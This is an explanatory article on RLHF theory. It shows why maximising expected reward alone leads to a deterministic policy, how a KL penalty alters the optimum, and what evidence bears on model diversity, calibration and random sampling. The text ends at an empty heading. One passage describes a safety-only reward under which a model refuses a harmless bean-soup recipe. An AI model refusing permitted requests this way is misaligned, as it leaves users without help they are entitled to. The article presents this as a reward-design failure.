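# Why maximising reward alone conflicts with generative modelling, and how a KL penalty changes the optimum

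## Language models as policies and as generators

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. Developers usually first fit it to a very large body of existing text, then train it further to make its answers useful to people. The best-known method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns from these comparisons to give answers a numerical score, and training shifts the language model towards answers with high scores.

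The first stage comes from statistics, which treats a language model as a generator fitted to a distribution of text. The second comes from the study of decision-making, which treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing what to do. The two descriptions are compatible for most purposes, but they have different implications for how varied a model's answers should be.

### Prompts, responses and rewards

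A user supplies a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, y. The model generates the response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). For example, a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 has probability 0.30. With a limit on length, the number of possible responses is finite but enormous. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) puts the number of twenty-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at about 9.5 × 10⁹³.

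A policy is a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability for every possible response. A reward r(x, y) is a number that grades a response y to a prompt x. The example here uses four responses to a single prompt, so the arithmetic can be done by hand. The table gives their probabilities under the reference policy π0, which is the model before any reward training.

| Response | Probability under π0 | Reward | Probability × reward |
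| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

So the commonest response is a mediocre one, the best response is B, C is nearly as good as B, and D is worthless. The last column sums to 0.735, the expected reward of the reference policy: the average score over a long run of samples. (No single response scores 0.735.) With many prompts, one averages again over the prompts, and the quantity to maximise is

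J(π) = E over prompts x, and over responses y drawn from π(·|x), of r(x, y).

Reward training changes the probabilities. It leaves the rewards as they are, at least while the reward function stays fixed.

### A whole response as one choice

Reinforcement learning normally deals with sequences of decisions, where a good decision has to take account of the situation it leads to. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as his first example. Switching the heater on changes the room's temperature, and the thermostat then has to act on the new temperature.

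The standard set-up for language models has no such chain, because each prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the model's earlier responses. The model writes a response, and the whole response gets one score. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The prompt is the context, meaning the information available before choosing, and each possible response is a lever. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) sets up RLHF this way, with prompts as states, full responses as actions and rewards between 0 and 1.

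We can treat a response of several hundred tokens as one choice because nothing outside the model intervenes between tokens; each chosen token is added to the text, and the model continues from there. Any model that works token by token thus defines, through the multiplication above, a single distribution over whole responses. When the score arrives only at the end, expected reward depends only on that distribution. The simplification fits less well for long conversations and for agents that call tools, where a response affects what the model sees next. Lambert notes that one can model multi-turn cases as longer chains of decisions.

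### The generator and the policy

In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to maximise the probability it gives to the training text. Suppose a prompt like the one in the table occurred a thousand times in that text, followed by A 500 times, B 300 times, C 150 times and D 50 times. The best fit gives these responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which reflect how common each response is, not how good it is. A model that put all its probability on A would fit terribly, since it would give zero probability to half of what people wrote.

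Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) write in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a generative model should capture a diverse distribution of samples, while a policy should choose the optimal action. The network, its weights and the probabilities π(y|x) are the same under either description, and only the test of success changes. For a generator fitted to the thousand cases, a probability of 0.05 on response D is correct, and 0 would be an error. A policy judged by reward would do better to move that 0.05 to a response with higher reward.

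To show what each stage of training produces, Lambert compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only the first stage, gives the name and then continues with unrelated fragments like those found on web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has had both stages, names George W. Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

### From human comparisons to a reward

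*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of the RLHF pipeline, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, hired labellers wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts, to produce the supervised model. Second, labellers ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons to predict which output a labeller would prefer. Third, they optimised the supervised model against the reward model on a further 31,000 prompts, using the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and moves probability towards the better ones in limited steps. The third step commonly also subtracts from the reward a penalty for drifting away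 from the supervised model, which then serves as the reference policy.

The second step needs a rule that connects comparisons, which people can supply, with scores, which they never state. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry rule, after a statistical model of 1952. If two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

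Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With the rewards in the table, people would prefer B to A about 60% of the time and B to D about 73% of the time. They would split 52.5% to 47.5% between B and C.

The formula contains only the difference r₁ − r₂, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Adding 5 to all four rewards would leave every predicted choice unchanged. This is harmless for policy optimisation because it would also add 5 to every policy's expected reward, so the best policy would stay the same.

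Training recipes have expanded since InstructGPT, and Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of a larger set of methods that includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a checker, such as a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and it doesn't require fitting a reward model. The expected reward has the same form however r(x, y) is computed.

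### Support, entropy and KL divergence

Three standard quantities describe how spread out a policy is and how far it has moved from another policy. We can compute them using a second policy, π, which gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each and A and D a probability of 0. Its expected reward is 0.95.

The support of a distribution is the set of responses to which it gives more than zero probability. The support of π is B and C. The support of the reference policy is all four responses.

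Entropy measures spread. One takes minus the logarithm of each probability, which is large for rare responses, and averages over the distribution itself:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y).

The even split between B and C has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The reference policy has an entropy of 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.285 + 0.150, or about 1.142 nats. The maximum for four responses is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, when all are equally likely. A policy that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero.

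The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions. It is the average, over samples from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π0(y) ).

KL(π‖π0) is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.30) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.15), or 0.857 nats. A and D drop out of the sum because π never produces them. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite. KL(π0‖π) averages over samples from the reference policy, half of which are A, and A has zero probability under π, so the ratio has a zero in its denominator. Because its value depends on which distribution supplies the samples, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

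### Three uses of the word "deterministic"

A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single response to each prompt. Engineers also use "deterministic" for two properties of the software that runs a model. Confusing either property with a deterministic policy makes it hard to see why maximising reward conflicts with generative modelling.

A language model's network only computes probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks the tokens. A sampling decoder draws each token at random according to its probability, while a greedy decoder always takes the most probable token. A setting called temperature, T, connects the two. The decoder divides the network's raw scores by T before converting them into probabilities. In a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal with four candidate tokens, the leading token has a probability of 0.453 at T = 2, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.869 at T = 0.5.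 Its probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature 0".

The network and the greedy decoder together behave as a deterministic policy, but the network's own distribution is as spread out as before, and changing the decoding setting makes the outputs varied again. Greedy decoding also chooses the most probable token regardless of reward. If each of the four responses in the table were a single token, greedy decoding of the reference policy would always return A, for a reward of 0.6, which is less than the average of 0.735 from plain sampling. A reward-greedy policy, which always chooses a response with the highest reward, would return B.

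The other property is reproducibility, which means that a second run gives the same output, bit for bit. Sampling can be reproducible because the "random" draws come from an algorithm that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed under the same conditions yields the same draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, in which users can set a seed for each request and get deterministic inference even at temperatures above zero. The policy is still stochastic, since across different seeds A, B, C and D would appear in proportion to their probabilities.

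Greedy decoding can fail to be reproducible. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve configurations, which differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in how many requests ran together. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve configurations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on that test disappeared. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that change can switch which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ.

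This can happen even when the processor does nothing random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives bitwise equal results every time. Drawing on that work, Hydari and Iqbal attribute much of the variation that users see to servers that process different people's requests together in batches of varying size. Better arithmetic and server software can remove this variation, but neither affects whether the policy itself is deterministic.

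### The conflict

Training that maximises only expected reward can always end in a deterministic policy that returns only the highest-reward response, which is B in the example. People expect a generative model to sample from a range of good responses, which this policy does not do.

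## Why a deterministic policy maximises expected reward

For a single choice, the proof that pure reward maximisation leads to a deterministic policy takes a few lines and uses only the fact that expected reward is a weighted average.

### Moving probability to a better response

Written out for the four responses in the example, the expected reward is

J(π) = π(A)·r(A) + π(B)·r(B) + π(C)·r(C) + π(D)·r(D).

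J is linear in the probabilities because it sums each probability multiplied by a constant reward. Moving an amount δ of probability from response y to response y′ therefore changes J by δ × (r(y′) − r(y)), whatever the other probabilities are. In the example, B scores 0.4 more than A, so moving 0.01 of probability from A to B adds 0.004 to J. This gain stays the same as B becomes more common, so J keeps increasing until A has no probability left.

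The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.735. Moving all of A's 0.50 probability to B adds 0.20, moving D's 0.05 adds 0.05, and moving C's 0.15 adds 0.015. All the probability is then on B, and the expected reward is 1.0. No policy can do better, because a weighted average of the four rewards cannot exceed the largest of them.

Geometry also shows this. The possible policies over four responses form a solid tetrahedron, which is an example of a probability simplex. Each corner is a deterministic policy, each edge contains the mixtures of two responses, and the interior contains the policies that give every response some probability, including the reference policy. Expected reward is a linear function of the policy, so unless it is flat, it can be increased from any interior point by moving to a face, then along the face to an edge, and finally along the edge to a corner. The same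 holds for any finite number of responses.

With many prompts, a policy can choose its response to each one separately, so the optimal policy gives the highest-reward response to every prompt. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts and may be unable to represent this policy exactly, so a particular training run may end at a different policy.

Korbak and colleagues write the optimum as π* = δₓ*, where x is text that the model produces, x* is the sequence with the highest reward, and δ is a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability at one point. On their account, maximising reward reduces to a search for x*, and any probability left on other sequences lowers the objective, though sometimes only slightly. In the example, leaving C at its original probability of 0.15 lowers expected reward by only 0.015, but nothing else in the objective offsets that loss, so the optimum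 gives C zero probability.

### Decisions in sequence

A model that writes token by token, or holds a conversation, makes a series of choices, and the argument for a single choice doesn't obviously carry over. The standard framework for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

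Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a process with finitely many actions and bounded rewards has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This policy does at least as well from every state as any other policy, including those that randomise or remember the whole history. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier draft of this textbook in describing the optimal policy in ordinary RLHF theory as "typically being deterministic and reward-greedy". Puterman's classic monograph, *Markov Decision Processes*, develops the theory in detail for finite-horizon and discounted problems.

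The proof repeats the argument about averages at every state. Write V*(s) for the highest value that any policy can reach from state s. Take an arbitrary policy and look at its first action, a. What the agent can still earn afterwards depends only on the state it lands in, so its later rewards are worth at most γ times the average of V* over the possible next states s′. The first action is therefore worth at most r(s, a) + γ·E[V*(s′)]. A policy that randomises its first action gets an average of such numbers, and no average exceeds the largest. This leads to the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

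V*(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V*(s′)] }.

An agent starts in state s and follows a deterministic policy that picks a maximising action in every state. After n steps, the expected value of the discounted rewards collected so far, plus γⁿ times V* at the state reached, is exactly V*(s). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V* is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the γⁿ term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The policy's value is therefore V*(s), and no randomised policy can beat it.

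For text of limited length, we can drop the discount and work backwards from the end. Suppose each of the four responses has two tokens, with B and D starting with p, and A and C starting with q. After p, the best second token completes B, for a reward of 1.0. After q, it completes C, for 0.9. So the best first token is p. If the model chose its second token by a coin toss, q would be the better start, since A and C average 0.75 while B and D average 0.5. The Bellman equation defines the value of each first token as the reward from its best continuation, and when the best continuation always follows, choosing at random never increases the expected reward.

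The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* show the linearity in another way, using the policy's occupancy measure. This is a table with one entry for each state and action, equal to the sum over all steps of the discounted probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action. A policy's value is the sum of each entry times the reward for that state and action, so the many-step problem is linear in the occupancy measure, just as the one-step problem is linear. For a fixed starting point, the corners of the set of possible tables correspond to deterministic policies.

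The theorem applies to conversation too. Agarwal and colleagues give a conversational agent as an example of an MDP, where the state is the transcript so far and the action is the next statement. If the state contains everything relevant, some optimal policy always gives the same reply to the same transcript.

The assumption of finitely many actions serves only to guarantee that a best action exists. If responses could be any length and a response of n tokens earned a reward of 1 − 1/n, a longer response would always earn more, so no policy would be optimal. Deterministic policies could still get arbitrarily close to a reward of 1, and randomising would not help. If response length is limited, a best response exists.

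### When responses tie

The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, but not that all of them are. A policy maximises expected reward if and only if it assigns probability only to best responses, and when there are several, it may divide the probability among them in any way. Korbak and colleagues note that if there are multiple optimal sequences, the probability would go only to those.

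Suppose C also earned 1.0. Every mixture of B and C would then have an expected reward of 1.0, so an even split would be exactly as good as always returning B. The optimal policies would form the whole edge between those two corners of the tetrahedron, with entropies from zero to 0.693 nats. So reward maximisation requires a deterministic policy only if each prompt has a unique best response.

How often that condition holds depends on the reward. *The Fundamental Theorem* notes that ties can be "extremely common", since an action and an exact copy of it, with the same rewards and consequences, always tie. Language has many near-duplicates, such as two wordings of one proof. A verifiable reward scores all correct solutions alike, so they all tie, and maximising the reward does not determine which of them the policy favours. That depends on the training algorithm's dynamics. A learned reward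 model outputs a real number with many digits, so exact ties between different texts should be rare.

Mixtures of B and C are optimal only if their rewards are exactly equal. If C earned 0.999, the policy that maximises expected reward would still never return it, although keeping it at a probability of 0.15 would lower expected reward by only 0.00015. A smaller difference between the rewards would make this loss smaller, but the mixture would still not be optimal. This matters for learned rewards, whose errors are likely to be much larger than 0.001.

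### A corner that a softmax model only approaches

Language models use the softmax function to convert each response's raw score z(y) into a probability proportional to exp(z(y)). An exponential is never zero, so every response keeps some probability as long as the scores are finite. If B's score exceeds each of the other three by 5, its probability is about 0.980, and a lead of 10 raises this to about 0.99986. The probability approaches 1 as the lead grows, but never reaches it at any finite lead.

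A softmax policy therefore has no optimum in the example, because its expected reward can get arbitrarily close to 1.0 but never reach it. The same is true of a model that applies softmax token by token. Such a model can also be nearly deterministic at each token while still spreading its probability over many responses. For example, if each of a response's 500 tokens has a probability of 0.999, the whole response has a probability of only about 0.61.

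The policy also approaches the corner gradually. If we treat the four scores as adjustable numbers, the derivative of expected reward with respect to z(y) is π(y) × (r(y) − J). At the reference policy this is 0.080 for B, 0.025 for C, −0.068 for A and −0.037 for D. Small steps along this gradient therefore raise C's score at first, because C's reward is above the current average of 0.735, and lower it once the average passes 0.9. All four derivatives approach zero near the corner, so progress slows. A run that stops early can leave a good deal of variety in place, even though removing it would raise expected reward.

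### Hidden states

The theorem for MDPs assumes that the agent observes the full state. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) constructed a problem in which that assumption fails and acting randomly helps. The problem has two states that look identical to the agent, and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives R is different in each state.

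A policy without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone. Since there is only one observation, a deterministic policy without memory must repeat the same action forever. At best it wins once, moves to the other state and loses at every later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its value is 1 − 9 = −8. A policy that chooses between the actions by a fair coin flip has an expected payoff of zero at every step, so its value is 0. The random policy's advantage grows without limit as R increases.

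However, Singh and colleagues also show that alternating the two actions does much better than flipping a coin. At worst, the agent loses once and then wins at every later step, for a value of −1 + 9 = 8, compared with 10 for an agent that can see the state. The alternating policy is deterministic, but the agent has to remember its last action. In general, if we treat the whole history of observations and actions as the state, the conditions of the theorem hold again and some deterministic policy is optimal.

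A language model conditions on the text so far, so it is more like the agent with memory. Suppose that 60% of the people who send a certain prompt want only B, the other 40% want only C, and the prompt doesn't indicate which group the sender belongs to. Always answering B satisfies 60% of them, while answering B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time satisfies only 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. The hidden preference changes the average reward of each response, but expected reward is still linear in the response probabilities, so a deterministic policy still maximises it. Randomness can help when the objective depends on several samples together and each is generated without access to the others.

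### Opponents and constraints

In rock–paper–scissors, a player who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who notices, while one who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against anyone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an MDP has only one decision-maker. *Markov decision problems*, a textbook treatment from a game-theory perspective, notes that some of its conclusions differ from those for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

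The earlier argument still applies against an opponent with fixed habits. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, and no mixture does better. Mixing helps when the player wants the best guaranteed result against an opponent who can adapt. The player then maximises the lowest of several expected rewards, one for each possible reply. Each of these is linear in the player's probabilities, but their minimum is not, and it can peak at a mixture rather than at a single move.

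A constraint on an average has a similar effect. Suppose B takes 400 tokens and the other three responses take 200 each, and the operator requires an average length of no more than 300. Always returning B breaks the limit. Always returning C meets it and earns 0.9. An even split between B and C has an average length of 300 and earns 0.95, the most that any permitted policy can earn. The objective is still linear and still has a maximum at a corner of the permitted set, but the limit cuts the tetrahedron and creates new corners halfway along the edges from B, where the policies are mixtures. If the operator instead capped every response at 300 tokens, B would be excluded and the best policy would again be deterministic, always returning C.

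### Objectives that are not linear

Squaring the rewards, taking their logarithms or adding a bonus for polite responses keeps the objective linear in the policy's probabilities, because expected reward is still a sum of those probabilities multiplied by constants. The argument for a deterministic policy no longer holds when the score of a response depends on how often the policy produces it.

The KL penalty introduces just such a dependence. Korbak and colleagues note that one can rewrite the penalised objective as an ordinary expected reward by folding the penalty into the reward of each response:

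r′(y) = r(y) + β·(ln π0(y) − ln π(y)).

The last term depends on the policy itself. As π(y) rises, r′(y) falls, so the gain from each further unit of probability shrinks and can reach zero before the policy becomes deterministic. A policy that always returns B has a KL divergence from the reference policy of ln(1/0.30), or 1.204 nats, so its penalised score is 1 − 1.204β. The reference policy has no penalty and scores 0.735, so for any β above about 0.22, always returning B scores worse than not training.

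### Exploration and perfect rewards

Korbak and colleagues argue that fixing two familiar problems in reinforcement learning would not remove collapse onto a single response, though they accept that both can make it worse. The two problems are poor exploration, where training never tries the good alternatives, and reward misspecification, where the reward differs from what the designers want.

Training algorithms usually learn from responses sampled from the model, so exploration is difficult. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, a hundred thousand samples will miss it about nine times out of ten, and training may settle on a worse one. Korbak and colleagues imagine perfect exploration, with sequences sampled uniformly from everything the model could write, and the optimal policy would still put all its probability on x*.

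This is correct because J depends on the policy and the rewards, not on how anyone discovered those rewards. Better exploration changes which corner a run is likely to approach. In the example, it would prevent a run from settling on C because it never sampled B. Exploration may well keep a model's outputs varied for longer during training, but it does not change the optimum. Even with perfect knowledge of all four rewards, "always B" would still maximise J.

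Their argument about perfect rewards combines a mathematical claim with a judgement about what people want. The mathematical claim is that the optimum is a point mass even when the reward captures human preferences exactly, which is true of any reward function with a unique best response. Xiong and colleagues mention that a policy maximising a reward for safety alone tends to avoid answering at all. Correcting that reward would only move the point mass from a refusal to a useful answer.

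No fixed reward for individual responses can make a spread-out policy the only optimum. Suppose a designer wants an even split between B and C. The split is optimal only if B and C have equal rewards and no other response has a higher reward, and in that case always returning B is optimal too. Fitting the rewards perfectly to human comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the rewards in the example predict that people would choose C over B 47.5% of the time, yet the policy that maximises those rewards never returns C.

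Even if x* is the best response, we would not want a model to produce only x*. This is a judgement that doesn't follow from the linearity of J. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that in translation or summarisation, a user may care only about the single best output, but they give two replies. First, a full distribution lets us measure a model's uncertainty, and the estimates from larger models are well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign match how often they are right. Second, the single most probable output is often poor, and methods that draw on the whole distribution can improve on it. Self-consistency, for example, samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer.

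The reply about uncertainty has some force even when one answer is enough, because a zero-entropy policy contains no information about how close the alternatives were. The other reply is weaker if the reward is perfect, because a policy that maximises reward returns the highest-scoring output, B, rather than the most probable one, A. Self-consistency also produces a single final answer, so it supports drawing varied samples to find a good response, but it doesn't show that users should receive varied responses.

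If people value variety, a "perfect" reward should account for it. But variety is a property of a set of responses, so a score for one response considered alone cannot measure it. A designer could put the model's earlier outputs into the prompt and reward each new response for being both good and different from them. The optimal policy could then be deterministic at every step and still give B first and C second. Korbak and colleagues are therefore right about any reward that scores each response in isolation, however accurate it is, but their argument does not cover objectives that score whole sets of responses.

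## Why generative models are expected to be stochastic

Always returning B provably maximises expected reward, but the proof doesn't show whether anyone should want a model that does this. The conflict with generative modelling also depends on the premise that a generative model should be stochastic, giving more than one response a real chance. This premise is a judgement about how people use models, and some of the reasons given for it are much stronger than others.

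### Diversity and fidelity

Xiong and colleagues argue that a generative model should give users both diversity and high fidelity, and that deterministically maximising reward compromises both. They illustrate fidelity with points on a plane, where the original data form several clusters and the reward increases towards the right. Maximising that reward alone would push the samples rightwards without limit, so they would no longer resemble any of the data.

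Their example from language is the safety reward mentioned earlier, which a model maximises by avoiding an answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a response that cannot hurt anyone and slightly less for anything riskier. A refusal always scores 1. A recipe for bean soup might score 0.999, because badly cooked beans can make people ill, so the optimal policy refuses to give the recipe. The safety score is accurate, since a refusal is the safest response, but the designers left helpfulness out of the reward.

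This is a good example of lost fidelity but a weak argument for randomness, because a policy that sampled evenly from the thousands of ways to word a refusal would be diverse but just as useless.

Korbak and colleagues' distinction between a policy and a generative model is more directly about diversity. On its own, though, it is close to a definition, because anyone who calls the network a generative model has already accepted that the whole distribution matters. To support that premise, we need cases where people lose something when the distribution shrinks to a single response.

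### Many good answers

Some prompts, such as a request for a café name or a short poem, have a huge number of good responses. When these responses tie on reward, a policy can maximise reward either by varying its responses or by always giving the same one. Someone who asks once for a café name loses nothing if the policy always returns the same good name. But if ten thousand people ask and all receive that name, it is no longer a good name, even though its score as a single response is unchanged.

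In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared poems from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, which had only the first stage of training, with poems from two "aligned" versions that had further training. They took five four-line poems from each model on each of four topics and collected 720 human judgments of random pairs, comparing them for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics, but never for pleasantness and only once for overall preference. Overall preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

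A reward model fitted to such preferences would probably favour pleasant poems over original ones. However, the experiment was small, and originality in one poem is different from variety across many, since a deterministic policy could return the same very original poem every time. The result is therefore better evidence about which poem reward training is likely to favour than about whether a model should return only one.

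### Uncertainty in the spread of answers

Even when a question has one right answer, the variety of a model's answers can show its confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In a calibrated model, for example, when the largest group has 70% of the samples, it is right about 70% of the time.

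Over 650 evaluations tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and trivia questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first. Many of the models with further training were not, and most of those were overconfident.

The proposed explanation is that the first stage of training penalises miscalibration. Suppose a model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, is 0.696. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should make such improvements if the model can easily predict how its own answers will be distributed.

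If the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy always gives the answer most likely to be right. When one answer is right 70% of the time and another 30%, all 50 samples would give the first. Confidence, measured by agreement among the samples, would be 100%, but the answer would be right only 70% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of the same model. The base model and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses human comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report for a similar finding, that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration on multiple-choice questions even when accuracy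 improves.

Still, the spread of a model's samples is not always a good guide to its uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of the samples. Their theory predicts that calibration can fail in this way because, on a hard problem, the model cannot anticipate its answer until it has worked through the steps.

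A deterministic policy can also put its uncertainty into words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites 2023 research which found that instruction-tuned models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words than in their own probabilities. A reward can encourage accurate statements of confidence. Suppose a response gives an answer and a confidence c, and earns 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating c = 1 earns 0.70 on average, while stating c = 0.7 earns the maximum, 0.79. The optimal policy gives the same response every time and still reports its uncertainty correctly. The argument from uncertainty is therefore strong against a reward for correctness alone, but much weaker against reward maximisation in general.

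### Voting and choosing among samples

Some methods improve a model's answers by drawing several samples. Best-of-n, for example, draws n responses, scores each and keeps the best. With four draws from the reference policy in the example, the chance of getting B at least once is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The expected reward of the best response is about 0.949, compared with 0.735 for a single draw. If the policy always returned A, the best of four responses would still have a reward of 0.6.

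Majority voting keeps the most common answer. Suppose each sample has a 40% chance of being right and a 15% chance of giving each of four different wrong answers. The winner of a vote over many samples is then almost certainly right. In the mathematics result from Nakkiran and colleagues, the most common answer was likewise nearly always right despite its modest share. Voting lowers accuracy if the most common answer is wrong. Misaki and Akiba (2025) note in *String Seed of Thought* that more varied answers also benefit some methods that generate many candidates and select the most promising.

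A policy that already returns B every time gains nothing from best-of-n with the same reward. Variety is useful when the selection step uses information the policy lacked, such as whether a program passes a test or how the person who asked reacts.

The earlier case of hidden preferences, in which 60% of people want only B and 40% want only C, shows how much this can matter. Now suppose each person sees two responses, drawn independently, and chooses between them. If p is the probability of B, the share of people who find neither response acceptable is

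0.6 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p².

Always returning B leaves 40% of people dissatisfied. The formula is lowest at p = 0.6, where 24% are dissatisfied. The optimal policy is now stochastic because the objective contains the squares of p and 1 − p and is therefore no longer linear in the probabilities.

But randomness is only the second-best solution here. A deterministic policy could satisfy everyone by returning B first and C second, if its input indicated which of the two responses it was writing. The case for random sampling is therefore strongest when many copies of a model work in parallel and cannot coordinate.

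### Requests for a random answer

Users sometimes ask for randomness outright, as with a coin flip, a random number between 1 and 100, or a simulated answer to an opinion poll. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, point out that such a task has no correct answer to check. Heads and tails are both valid results, and only their frequencies over many flips can be wrong. A reward that scores each flip separately must therefore give both results the same score, which makes "always heads" an optimal policy. This seems to be the hardest reason for stochastic output to dispute, because a policy that always returns heads has failed at the task.

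Current models often fail to choose randomly when asked. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to make several kinds of random choice, 200 times each, at temperature 1. It returned heads in 85% of coin flips, 42 in 78% of requests for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 about half the time. They also asked for results in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and it returned A every time. On some of these targets, the leading option's raw score was so far ahead that the requested 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, and the highest setting available was 2.

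Jang and colleagues then compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five target distributions. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. For example, a coin that lands heads 85% of the time has a distance of 0.35 from a fair coin.

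| Model family | Base model, average error | Instruction-tuned version, average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

All three base models failed on both of the more complicated five-way targets. The instruction-tuned Llama model did better than its base on one target, the 70/30 split, with an error of 0.02 against 0.15. Mistral's error also more than doubled after instruction tuning, which its developers describe as imitation of example answers without RLHF. Reward maximisation therefore can't be the only cause of the narrowing.

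West and Potts tested language models on games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent could see the model's probabilities for its next move and played the best reply to the most likely one. In rock–paper–scissors, the win rate minus the loss rate was −15 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model and about −50 points for Meta's aligned version. In a hide-and-seek game, where the ideal player's margin is about 71 points, the base model's was 51 and the aligned version's was −38.

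More recent and larger models have the same trouble with random numbers. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on fifteen distributions. They asked each model for a single number from each distribution in 1,000 separate requests, then tested whether the numbers could plausibly have come from that distribution. Ten of the eleven models failed on all fifteen. A test on 1,000 samples can detect fairly small deviations, so a model can fail without always returning the same number. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single response, the median model passed 7% of the tests and the best passed 40%.

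### When one good answer is enough

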